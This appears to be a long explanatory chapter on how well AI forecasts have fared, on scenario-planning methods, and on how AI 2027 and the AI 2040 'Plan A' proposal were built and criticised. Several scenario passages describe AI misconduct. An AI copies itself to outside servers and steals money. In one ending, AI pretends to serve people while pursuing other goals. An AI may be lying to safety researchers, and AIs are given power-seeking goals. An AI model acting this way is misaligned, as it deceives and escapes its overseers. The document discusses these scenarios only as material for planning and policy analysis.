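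The forecasts for Cybench were the most clearly wrong. Epoch AI concluded from the few dozen explanations respondents wrote that some had ignored the trend and relied on a sense that the test was hard. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because a model that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny.

Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate, so a year of benchmark results gave little evidence about when HLMI will arrive. Forecasters can also expect the same scores next year but disagree about how much they matter. Lifland, for example, forecasts AGI decades earlier than Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, partly because he trusts benchmarks more than Erdil does as a guide to real ability.

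The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, which gives these forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% to every question. Three questions are too few to judge the respondents' accuracy, however. On weapons, respondents reasoned that AI would struggle to invent new threats. They overlooked that a model could also reach the higher rating by giving real help to people with only basic training.

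Revenue was the biggest surprise. The survey gave a starting point of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated figure therefore explains roughly 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose 4.8-fold in a year and many respondents had expected it to double or triple.

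They overestimated public concern about threefold. Some had expected job losses and safety fears to make AI a leading political issue within the year.

### Eighteen months of forecasts compared

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd, a LEAP panelist, compares several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the previous year and a half. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders mostly overestimated it somewhat.

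Much of the evidence on forecast accuracy comes from LEAP's early questions. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026. It did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

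Todd's own forecasts were more bullish than most but still too low on benchmarks. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, by the end of 2026. That was well above the average forecast for any group, but AI reached 53% a year before that date. He was closer on time horizons, which he predicted would reach six hours by the end of 2026. His revenue forecast of $225 billion across the leading companies by the same date may have been too high.

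The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the researchers' median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee it, in a July 2025 forecast that Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

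The median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. OpenAI's solution came 14 years before that deadline, but the forecast would still get a respectable Brier score of 0.16. When a yes-or-no question has a distant deadline, there is no extra penalty for expecting the event much too late.

Todd suggests that when a company leader says something will happen in six months, readers should expect it in six to eighteen. The site AI Forecast Ledger gives a harsher assessment in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By September it had settled five well-known public predictions and marked only one, the olympiad gold, as correct. The four misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by then. But the site picks the "loudest" predictions,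 which are likely to be bolder than the same people's answers if asked for a probability. It also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a complete miss, so its tally and Todd's rule could both be right.

Todd's comparison is biased in the other direction, because many of its forecasts were for the end of 2026 and he was writing in October. He could already see which forecasts AI had passed, but it was too early to show that any were too high. This bias can't explain errors as large as those on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, but the overall results could look less one-sided in January.

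Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. This is compatible with the surprise about AI revenue, because even $100 billion a year is only about a third of 1% of American GDP, and some of that money comes from customers abroad.

### Why the errors ran mostly one way

AI began to improve faster in 2024, and forecasters were slow to believe that the faster pace would last. Todd says that in early 2025 he could not tell whether it would continue or progress would return to its earlier rate, so he often chose a number halfway between the two. This hedge was reasonable for any single question, but when the fast trend continued, everyone who used it was too low on almost every benchmark at once.

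Benchmark scores also tend to rise slowly at first and then quickly. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. If it keeps gaining two points every six months, it will reach 12% two years later, but if it keeps doubling, it will reach 64%. Todd had put too much weight on steady gains relative to doubling. Companies also train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, which speeds up the progress that these questions measure.

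In the XPT, superforecasters may have assumed that things would stay roughly as they were, which is often the best first guess in geopolitics. That assumption would have helped their forecasts of climate technology and hurt their forecasts of AI, which matches the pattern of their errors.

Social effects depend on whether firms reorganise and whether voters start caring more about AI than about prices or immigration, as well as on what AI can do. Epoch AI adds that forecasters had less good data on such effects to extrapolate from. Without a clear trend, they had to guess how quickly institutions and opinions would respond, and they had no shared reason to guess too low. Revenue is the main exception. It is an economic measure, but it depends closely on whether AI has become useful enough to buy, so forecasters underestimated it much as they underestimated benchmark results.

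Forecasters were also overconfident. Carlini (2025) asked readers of his website for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the answers to various questions about AI. If the readers had been well calibrated, about 90% of their ranges would have contained the answer. On a question about how well AI would do in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and so scattered that no outcome could have fallen inside more than half of them, so Carlini could see the overconfidence before the result was known. The same overconfidence appeared on every question, among people who expected fast progress as well as those who expected slow progress.

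A forecaster who moves every date earlier to correct for past errors could easily overshoot. AI Digest's respondents, answering after several years of surprises, overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and were almost exactly right on two other benchmarks. The surprises also come from fewer separate tests than it seems. Steinhardt's contests and the XPT both used MATH and MMLU, AI Digest and LEAP both covered FrontierMath, and some of the same people took part in more than one of these exercises.

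The four AI outcomes in the XPT were not independent tests of the superforecasters' judgement, because rapid improvement in language models drove all four. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and their view of AI would almost certainly have been wrong. But someone who gave such improvement a 5% chance, and expected it to bring about all four outcomes, would have been surprised only once. Nearly all the recent evidence comes from this one period of fast progress, so it is a poor guide to how forecasters would do if progress slowed.

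The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. The institute plans to check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead differ from other forecasters in their views on long-term risk.

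## Building a set of alternative scenarios

A planner who relies on one forecast of AI will be badly prepared if it is wrong, and recent forecasts have often been wrong. In scenario planning, the planner looks for decisions that would turn out reasonably well in each of several possible futures.

### From nuclear war to oil

Herman Kahn's scenarios had more lasting influence than his list of likely innovations for the year 2000, which was less than half right. At RAND in the 1950s he studied how a nuclear war might start. He had no past cases to extrapolate from, so he wrote out imagined crises step by step. In *The Year 2000*, he and Wiener explained that a scenario should show how a situation could come about, and what each side could do at each step to prevent it, redirect it or help it along. Even an unlikely scenario could therefore help people find the points where their decisions would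 matter.

Pierre Wack and his colleagues at the oil company Shell adapted the method for business, as he described in two *Harvard Business Review* articles in 1985. Their first scenarios, in 1971, mostly varied obvious unknowns such as the oil price and economic growth. Managers already knew that these could turn out high or low, so the scenarios gave them little help with decisions. Wack then focused on separating what was already settled from what was still uncertain. His example of something settled was a flood on the Ganges, which is certain to reach people downstream within days of heavy monsoon rain on the upper river.

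Wack thought the oil market was in a similar position. Demand was rising, but some exporting countries would soon earn more than they could usefully spend, so they had good reason to leave oil in the ground. He concluded that a supply crisis was coming and that only its timing and form were uncertain. Shell's managers still expected plentiful cheap oil, so he also wrote a scenario in which they were right, and showed that it needed three "miracles" at once, including huge new discoveries and exporters willing to pump whatever their customers wanted. Oil prices roughly quadrupled in the months after October 1973.

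### The procedure

Planners have developed many versions of the method since then, but most include these steps:

1. Fix the decision that the scenarios should inform.
2. List the forces that could affect how it turns out.
3. Separate the forces whose course is largely predictable from the uncertain ones.
4. Choose the most important uncertainties as axes.
5. Write a consistent story for each combination worth keeping.
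6. Test the possible decisions against every story.
7. Name early signs that would show which future is arriving.

Two axes with two ends each give four scenarios, few enough for readers to remember. AI has more than two important uncertainties, so recent projects have started with more combinations and then reduced the number.

### Nine yes-or-no questions

The scenarios Özcan and colleagues wrote for the Centre for Future Generations are a well-documented example. The Centre worked on them from August 2024 to April 2025 for policymakers deciding on AI investment, international agreements and safety research, a much broader set of decisions than Shell's.

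The team listed 25 factors that could change such decisions and kept nine. It dropped a shortage of training data, for example, because its main effect is to make AI research harder to automate, and the list already covered that. It dropped job losses because they depend largely on how well AI can work on its own.

Each of the nine became a yes-or-no question with a definition. AI research counts as automated if AI can speed up the whole process at least threefold. An international agreement counts if at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, accept binding limits on developing the most advanced models.

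Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of answers. The team reduced these by removing sets that contained two or three answers it considered incompatible. For example, it ruled out an all-out race between the United States and China in any world where AI can't automate AI research, because it thought governments would not otherwise give AI such high priority. This rule alone removes 128 combinations, but it is questionable, since governments can race towards an ability they only expect AI to have.

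The team also left out futures in which powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It considered these futures plausible but less useful for planning, and wanted to keep the set small.

Grouping similar combinations produced ten draft stories, which the team revised after comments from 20 outside experts. At first it had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict. The experts' comments suggested that a long standoff was also plausible, so the team gave that scenario both endings. The final set has five scenarios with two endings each:

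| Scenario | Main events | First ending | Second ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Training data runs short and progress slows | AI stocks crash, but cheap and useful AI spreads | A late breakthrough reaches open models, and hackers exploit it |
| Big AI | A few American companies dominate | European and open models give customers an alternative | American companies threaten to leave Europe, then suspend services |
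| Diplomacy | An AI copies itself to outside servers and steals about $140,000, which alarms governments | Countries agree to license advanced AI | A US–China agreement holds back releases but starts to weaken |
| Arms race | The United States and China run secret state projects | War over Taiwan | A nuclear standoff leads to a monitored truce |
| Take-off | AI takes over its own development | Great abundance, with machines helping to govern | AI only pretends to serve people and pursues other goals |

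The Centre for Future Generations sorts its five scenarios by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. Progress is gradual in Plateau and Big AI, which differ in how concentrated development is. It is fast in the other three, which differ mainly in how governments respond, a difference that a grid with only those two axes would not show.

### One policy in two futures

The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* tests policies for Europe against the five scenarios. For example, it considers research into protecting the safeguards on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, from removal. It describes this research as critical in Plateau but less urgent in Big AI.

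In the second ending of Plateau, a company called OmniAI releases a capable model with safeguards designed to survive modification. A research group breaks the safeguards in December 2027 without making the model less capable. Hackers then use altered versions to attack retailers, logistics networks and local governments. Better safeguards could have prevented much of the damage.

In Big AI, the American government effectively bans the open release of the most powerful models, so there are fewer models to protect. Europe's main problem is its dependence on a few American companies, so it might have gained more by spending the money on its own data centres. The research could still help if it came early enough, because the ban follows a wave of deepfakes made with open models, and stronger safeguards might have weakened the case for a ban. Europe would then have kept an alternative to the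 dominant companies.

The Centre rated other policies in the same way:

| Policy | Plateau | Big AI | Take-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research to protect open-weight models | Critical | Less urgent | Highly valuable |
| Special zones with faster permits for data centres | Valuable | Essential | Critical |
| Making European industries indispensable partners for AI companies | Useful | Most valuable | Less relevant |
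| Preparing the tax system for the loss of human jobs | Lower urgency | Important | Critical |

The Centre began with more than 40 policies and kept 20 that did well across the scenarios. This method favours measures that are at least somewhat useful in every scenario. The ratings don't compare each policy with the best alternative use of the same money, so a policy could be useful in all five scenarios and still be a poor choice.

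### Signs that tell the futures apart

An early sign is useful only if it differs between scenarios. In both Big AI and Take-off, AI has sped up progress at leading companies to about 1.5 times its earlier pace by mid-2026, so a speed-up of that size would not help tell them apart. The scenarios diverge in 2027. In Take-off, research at the two leading companies goes three times as fast as before, and AI produces promising ideas of its own. In one ending of Big AI, agents speed up engineering but still can't generate promising hypotheses.

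Plateau diverges from the other scenarios earlier, because in Plateau progress has flattened by late 2026. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is therefore evidence against Plateau.

The Centre also estimated scores on RE-Bench, the test of machine-learning research tasks. In Take-off the best score is 1.21 at the end of 2025, while in the slower scenarios it starts at 0.75 and rises by about 0.05 to 0.1 a year. AI Digest's survey organisers recorded an actual score of 1.13, which again favours the faster scenarios. However, the survey used a starting score of 0.60, so the two sets of figures may not be strictly comparable.

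These signs don't help distinguish between Diplomacy, Arms race and Take-off. A planner would instead have to watch political developments, such as whether governments are pooling safety research or taking over their countries' AI companies.

### The British government's scenarios

Britain's Government Office for Science used a similar method for its first set of scenarios, written in 2023 and described in its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*. The team chose five uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. It eliminated the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

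For the 2026 set, the Government Office for Science added a sixth uncertainty by separating AI's effect on jobs from how widely people use it. It scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability, but Slow Burn scores 4 for security and Open Frontier only 2. In Open Frontier, freely available models are nearly as good as the best closed ones, and attackers generally outpace defenders. Comparing the two scenarios shows that the amount of harm could depend on who has access to AI rather than on how capable it is.

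The Centre for Future Generations presents its scenarios as stories about fictional companies, with a date for each event, while the British scenarios mostly describe conditions in 2030. The stories make it easier to see how one event leads to another and to notice an implausible step. The British descriptions are easier for a ministry to adapt to its own work.

The two sets also treat government action differently. Treaties and bans are part of the Centre's plots, so someone testing a new policy has to work out how it would interact with them. The British scenarios mostly avoid this problem by leaving out British policy. But in Augmented Growth, allied countries agree on international safety standards, which Britain would presumably have helped to write.

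The Office acknowledges that it generally assumes more capable AI will be more widely used. As a result, none of its scenarios focuses on a future where AI is extremely capable but most organisations hardly use it. Economists who expect slow adoption think something like this is likely, and policies that rely on AI to raise tax revenue or improve public services would struggle in such a future.

The Department of Health and Social Care narrowed the range further when it adapted the scenarios. It assumed AI would be highly capable, because it thought the important question was how the health system would use and govern AI. So it kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. These three can help it plan for rapid change, but they don't cover what would happen if hospitals reorganised around expected improvements in AI that never came.

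### Whether to attach probabilities

The Centre considered giving probabilities but decided against it because it wanted readers to think about each future and the decisions that could lead there. The British scenarios have no probabilities either, and the Office argues that gathering more data or calculating odds can't resolve deep uncertainty.

There are also practical reasons to leave probabilities out. A ministry that saw 50% next to one scenario might plan only for that one. The probabilities may depend on what readers do. If a treaty is more likely when governments prepare for one, a fixed figure could discourage them from preparing.

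The main objection is that readers will supply their own probabilities, often by treating all the scenarios as equally likely. In the British set, AI progress takes off in one of the five scenarios, which would imply a 20% chance. In the Centre's set, progress is fast in three of the five, which would imply 60%. The two categories don't match exactly, but most of the difference comes from how each team divided up the possibilities. The Centre gave fast progress three scenarios because governments could respond to it in different ways, which doesn't make fast progress any more likely.

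Climate researchers had the same argument in 2001, after the UN's climate panel published emissions scenarios without probabilities. Stephen Schneider objected that policymakers would have to guess the odds themselves, knowing less than the people who wrote the scenarios. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had helped write them, replied that scientists usually base probabilities on repeated observations, which don't exist for the choices societies will make over a century.

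This reply is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but planners still have to decide how much to spend on each possibility. The health department implicitly judged probability when it set aside the scenarios in which progress slows. Wack had also judged probability, since a future that needs three miracles is obviously unlikely.

Planners can often manage with a rough range for a scenario's probability. Suppose a policy costs £1 billion and would prevent £20 billion of damage, but only if AI takes off. On average it pays for itself if the chance of takeoff is above 5%, so officials whose estimates range from 10% to 40% can all support it. If the policy cost £5 billion, the chance would have to be above 25%, and the officials would disagree about whether it was worth the money.

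Attaching probabilities to events instead of scenarios also helps. A question such as whether AI will be able to triple the speed of AI research by 2030 has to resolve yes or no, so forecasters can give each answer a probability and be scored later. The scenarios can then describe what would follow from each answer.

Wack also warned against using three scenarios that differ along a single scale, because managers tend to treat the middle one as the forecast. The British set has three speeds of AI progress ("slowing", "continuing" and "taking off"), so its readers may treat "continuing" as the forecast.

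### Tying forecasts to decisions

In their 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to choose and structure scenarios rather than to set dates to plan around. Defence planners prepare for an attack on Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Governments could likewise prepare for AI futures that are plausible, consequential and neglected.

Officials want forecasts to show what difference a decision would make. A 20% chance of some event is of little use to an official who doesn't know whether any available policy would change it. Two forecasts, one that assumes the policy and one that doesn't, would help more. If experts put the chance of a serious AI-enabled cyberattack at 20% without a new defence programme and 12% with it, the official can compare the reduction with the programme's cost.

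Sarma and colleagues also recommend deciding in advance what evidence should make a government reconsider its plans. They suggest doing so if AI completes several-week software projects on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research. Either would cast doubt on plans that assume AGI is a long way off.

Both triggers need more precise definitions. For the first, officials would need another way to confirm that AI could do several weeks' work, because METR's main test can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The second trigger depends on what counts as a share of research. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them in October, but they could still be doing far less than half of the research, since researchers may give them only a small part of it.

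Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that set off a fixed response, even when they are precisely defined. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were meant to last for years, and no single achievement led to a dramatic change in policy. The right threshold is hard to choose in advance, and people argue about what it means once AI has crossed it. A trigger should therefore start a review, and officials should decide on the response when they know more about the circumstances.

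They propose tracking five areas in such reviews: reasoning on unfamiliar problems, the automation of AI research, economic effects, investment in computing power, and abilities that affect national security. Each is relevant to a dispute about the future of AI. For example, if models keep improving as companies spend more on training, that is evidence against the view that current methods are reaching their limits.

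The indicators can go out of date quickly. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues listed FrontierMath as a test on which AI was still well below expert level, but by September the best score was 94%. This supports their warning that annual reviews would be too slow if AGI arrives in the late 2020s.

Some preparations must start before any trigger occurs. A government can wait for job losses to appear before it expands unemployment benefits, but it may need years to pass the laws and build the administration needed to do so. Sarma and colleagues therefore favour starting now on measures that would be useful whenever AGI arrives, such as hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test AI systems. They acknowledge that if the shortest timelines are right, many of these preparations will not be ready in time.

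### Does scenario planning improve decisions?

Shell is the most famous success of scenario planning, but much of the story comes from Wack, who ran the exercise. It is also a single case, and people remember it because the crisis came. A company that prepared for a crisis that never happened would be less likely to become famous for its planning.

Controlled evidence on scenario planning is limited. In a 2013 experiment with management students, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that the method improved the quality of decisions and made the students less likely to change their choice when the same facts were worded differently. This suggests that it can help individuals think more clearly, but students working on a set exercise don't face the budgets, rivalries and changes of leadership that affect decisions in a ministry.

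René Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum followed large companies for longer. In 2008 they assessed how well each company's methods for studying the future matched its needs, and in 2015 they looked at its results. The best-prepared companies were 33% more profitable than average, and their market value had grown three times as fast. But the study covered many kinds of foresight besides scenarios, and well-run companies may be more likely both to study the future and to make money.

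There is even less evidence on whether AI scenarios improve decisions. The Government Office for Science reports that departments have used its scenarios widely and regularly ask for them. This shows that officials find the scenarios helpful, but not that they make better decisions by using them. A department could start to test this by recording what it planned to do before a scenario exercise, what it changed afterwards and how those changes worked out.

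## Writing one detailed scenario

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* by starting from the present, writing what it thought would happen next, and continuing from there until the story reached an ending. Teams that build scenario sets, by contrast, usually choose the main uncertainties first and then write the stories.

### One period at a time

Kokotajlo had tried this alone in August 2021 with *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario covering 2022 to 2026. When the AI Futures Project released *AI 2027*, he said he had meant to continue the earlier story to AGI and beyond but "chickened out". He got many things wrong in the 2021 scenario, but more than a year before ChatGPT he predicted sweeping controls on chip exports, training runs costing $100 million, and models that reason in text before answering.

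The AI Futures Project wrote a full draft of *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025. It then scrapped the draft and repeated the process.

Each step of *AI 2027* takes the earlier steps as given and describes what would follow. Someone answering a list of questions might give China a 30% chance of stealing a leading AI model and the American government a 20% chance of nationalising an AI company, without considering whether the theft would make nationalisation more likely. Someone writing a story that includes the theft has to decide how the government responds. In *AI 2027*, China steals a model in February 2027. The White House responds by putting military and intelligence staff on the company's security team and authorising cyberattacks on China's leading developer, but leaves the company in private hands.

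AI 2027 says it wasn't written to reach any particular ending. The first draft that satisfied its authors ended with the "race". They then wrote the more hopeful "slowdown" from roughly the same premises and revised it several times.

### What the authors drew on

The team had run about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies, and more than 100 people commented on drafts. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content, and Scott Alexander rewrote it in a more engaging style. The vividness of a passage is therefore a poor guide to how much research went into it.

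FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied independent forecasts of timelines, takeoff and revenue. According to *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the company's forecasters looked at how long the fastest-growing companies had taken to go from $1 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue. That time had been shrinking, so a leading AI company could plausibly do it in four years, faster than any company before it.

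The team also published five research supplements, which the AI Futures Project's *Research* page presents as support for forecasts that the main text couldn't fully justify. Some readers assumed that the authors had run these models first and then turned the results into a story. Kokotajlo later recalled that the team had worked on the story and the supplements in parallel for months, and that some supplements had affected the story much more than others:

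| Supplement | Effect on the story |
|---|---|
| Compute | The authors copied its figures directly into the story |
| Timelines | Mostly a check that 2027 was plausible; the year itself came from Kokotajlo's own median at the time |
| Takeoff | Helped the authors choose the milestones and how much AI speeds up research at each one |
| AI goals | Persuaded the authors to give the AIs goals that are useful for almost any purpose, such as gaining power |
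| Security | Confirmed that the theft of a model was likely and informed decisions about cyberattacks |

Errors in the timelines model, such as those titotal found, therefore undermine the plot less than errors in the compute figures would.

### From a chip forecast to an event

In March 2027 of the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds Agent-3, an AI that codes better than any human. It runs 200,000 copies, and its algorithms improve four times as fast as they would without AI. The number of copies comes from a chain of estimates:

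1. Dean estimated that in March 2025 the world had AI chips equivalent to 10 million of Nvidia's H100s. He projected growth of 2.25 times a year, to 100 million by December 2027.
2. He expected the leading company's share to grow as well, giving it the use of about 7 million in early 2027.
3. He assumed that it would use 6% of this computing power, or about 400,000 H100s' worth, to run AI researchers.
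4. The same chips can run many slow copies of an AI or a few fast ones. Dean worked out the two extremes for a smaller group of chips. Scaled up to OpenBrain's budget, they are about 1.8 million copies writing 45 tokens (word fragments) a second, or 4,000 copies writing 1,350. He settled on 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second.
5. The authors put 200,000 copies in the story. They judged these equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working 30 times as fast.

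That workforce could write as much code as 1.5 million top programmers. Algorithms improve only four times as fast, though, because the company still has to wait for experiments and each extra coder adds less than the last. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to computing power. If computing power kept growing at its usual rate, overall progress would be about 2.5 times as fast.

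AI 2027 couldn't have given OpenBrain 200 million copies at that speed without contradicting the chip forecast. It also couldn't easily have had the company devote most of its chips to running AI researchers, because they would have had too little computing power left for their experiments.

Other steps were matters of choice. Dean called his balance between the number of copies and their speed naive speculation, and his supplement uses 50% more copies than the story. The difference probably matters little, because 50% more labour raises research output by only about 10% with the value Kwa used for labour's contribution in his simplified model.

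What OpenBrain does with Agent-3 depends on the authors' view of how managers behave under competition, since the number of chips doesn't determine this either. In the story, the company keeps the AI in-house, retains its human engineers as managers and starts training Agent-3 in research taste. Its safety researchers can't tell whether Agent-3 has become more honest or just better at lying, and the company carries on.

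Dean considered his forecasts of chip production and ownership relatively independent of the story in *AI 2027*, but warned that his figures for how the company would use its chips depended much more on the story's rapid AI progress. For example, the 6% figure depends on AI already being good enough to be worth running as a researcher. The supplement is therefore evidence that OpenBrain could run a huge coding workforce if it had Agent-3, but not that anyone will have built such an AI by March 2027.

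### Scenario workshops

People can try the method in a few hours. At a workshop Lifland helped run, participants each wrote a five-stage scenario from the present to superintelligence. They then reviewed one another's scenarios in groups of three and revised their own.

Reviewers were asked to imagine that a colleague's scenario had come true up to a certain stage, and to say when they would then expect superintelligence. Suppose one participant originally expects it in 2029 and another in 2040. Those dates alone don't show which part of the scenario they disagree about. If the second would also say 2029 after seeing the first two stages happen, the two agree about what those stages would lead to but disagree about whether those stages will happen. If she would still say 2040, she doubts the later stages.

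Nearly all of the 23 people who filled in the feedback form said the workshop was a good use of their time, and they generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion. Lifland thought the workshop was useful mostly because it got people to do something they already wanted to do.

Dean and a colleague later ran a version for a student group, with two hours of reading and discussion followed by four hours of alternating between writing and talking. They dropped the questions about superintelligence dates and asked for forecasts on seven benchmarks instead. They thought dropping those questions was an improvement, but that three benchmarks would have been enough for the time available.

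### From prediction to recommendation

*AI 2040* uses the method to test its team's own policy proposal, Plan A. The test, which the team calls "scenario scrutiny", is to try to write a detailed, plausible story in which the proposal succeeds. The team believes that most AI policy proposals fail it.

The AI Futures Project starts from the premise that companies will probably build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years, without an adequate plan for controlling it. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that team members put the chance that misaligned AI causes human extinction at 10% to 30%. If companies do align their AI, the team expects a tiny group of people to control the world's only superintelligences, perhaps for months, and to have the chance to take over the world.

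They also assume that no company will have a long lead over its rivals or give up much of its lead for safety. Kokotajlo asked for an informal show of hands on this at a talk to roughly 100 people, about 40% of whom worked at leading AI companies. The typical answer was that a company that had fully automated its AI research would be three months ahead and would give up one of those months to work more safely.

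ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, a Japanese summary, gives the main steps of the deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China agree to pause the training of new models, while companies keep running existing ones |
| By 2030 | Most other countries join |
| 2030–2035 | Governments let AI improve in stages, up to the level of top human experts |
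| 2035 | AI does about 85% of all work, the economy doubles in a year, and each American receives about $1 million a year |
| 2035–2039 | Governments hold AI at that level while researchers learn to align it reliably |
| 2040 | Governments relax the limit, and superintelligence follows |

*Introducing Plan A*, a post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, explains how the deal works. Only a few companies can design or make advanced chips, so the two governments can control the supply of new ones. They trace existing chips through sales records and move them to licensed data centres that both sides inspect.

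The team estimates that this would find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. This limits how long the story's governments can safely wait. The deal might also collapse, as arms control treaties have. Ten years is therefore a compromise between allowing enough time for alignment research and finishing before the agreement fails or someone cheats successfully.

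Under the deal, companies also have to publish their research, but not their models. A company that can't keep a better algorithm to itself has less reason to invest in finding one, so more of the progress comes from adding chips, which inspectors can count. Each side can also still destroy the other's AI chips, which discourages cheating.

Four shorter branches, called Plans B, C, D and S, cover other ways the United States could respond. Plan C allows much less time for alignment research than Plan A. Plan D is the baseline for estimating how much the deal would cut AI companies' profits. Plan S is a much longer halt to AI development. Kokotajlo gave the branches less detail and left some of their endings ambiguous, so a reader can't compare them with Plan A on equal terms.

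According to Alexander, the main story follows the rule that the United States makes only good choices, while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart it when they have reason to. The scenario therefore had to explain why China would sign the deal and what would stop it from cheating, but could assume that Washington would want the deal.

### Objections to the politics

Some critics reject the premise. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, quoted in the blogger Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, found the plan so implausible that he didn't know where to start. He doesn't believe that superintelligence would be close to all-powerful, so he sees much less reason for a deal.

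Others accept that AI could be dangerous but doubt that governments would cooperate. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares Plan A to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. According to tportal's Croatian report *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, Kokotajlo expects an American president to panic about AI at some point and hopes people will already be discussing ideas like Plan A by then. If that happens, a plan that is politically impossible today could still be useful later.

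A panicking president would also need China to agree to Plan A. Séb Krier, an AI policy specialist, called the plan deeply naive and complained that its authors expect China to like it because it fixes everything. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that China is losing the AI race and will increasingly see how bad the present course is for it, so a tie enforced by treaty would be an improvement.

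This explains why China might want a deal but not why both countries would accept the same one. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that the terms most attractive to Beijing, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to refuse. A deal that preserved America's lead would look to Beijing like a way of holding China back. Because the scenario assumes that Washington chooses well, it doesn't test whether Washington would accept the terms Beijing wants.

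A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the Chinese half of the scenario was also too simple. The scenario distinguishes between the interests of the American president, Congress and company heads, but it treats China largely as a single actor. A treaty that made Chinese citizens much richer could still weaken the leaders who have to sign it. Another commenter answered that those leaders would be in even more danger if the United States won the race.

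A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked why the American government doesn't just take over the AI companies. If politicians believe superintelligence is coming, he argued, they won't leave it in private hands, and if they don't, they have no reason to make a deal with China. In its response to Krier, the AI Futures Project says it doesn't consider nationalisation the best policy. That is a reason for the government not to nationalise the companies, but it isn't evidence that the government wouldn't do so.

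Krier also feared that inspections and the power to shut down data centres would give governments new tools of repression. The authors replied that an American president can already commandeer AI companies or block their exports, and that public research would let everyone see what the government sees. But public research wouldn't by itself stop a government from misusing a power to shut companies down.

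The plan also doesn't specify how countries would settle disputes. One critic objected that the AI Futures Project had described only half a deal, with detailed rules for monitoring chips but no procedure for making decisions. One author replied that they had debated how much structure to include and had deliberately left countries to handle problems case by case. The author said this would still be much better than the present situation.

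Another commenter used the same method, writing a short story to show how this could go wrong. In it, an Indian company publishes a paper about a training method but leaves out important details. American regulators have 200 staff, many complaints and no clear proof that anything is wrong, so the matter drags on for months. Rival companies copy the method. When tests finally suggest that it may be making AIs more inclined to scheme, the president has to persuade other world leaders to give up a profitable technique because of a worrying score on a technical test.

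The commenter concluded that regulators could slow the improvement of algorithms by a factor of two at most, and that governments should dismantle the chip industry instead. Such a low limit would be a serious problem for Plan A, because Dean had conceded on a podcast that publishing research would not slow that improvement enough by itself, so most of the slowdown would have to come from regulators. A member of the team said that dismantling the industry might be as good as Plan A or better, but he worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would then have a larger advantage, because nobody else would have advanced AI.

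### What the method reveals, and where it misleads

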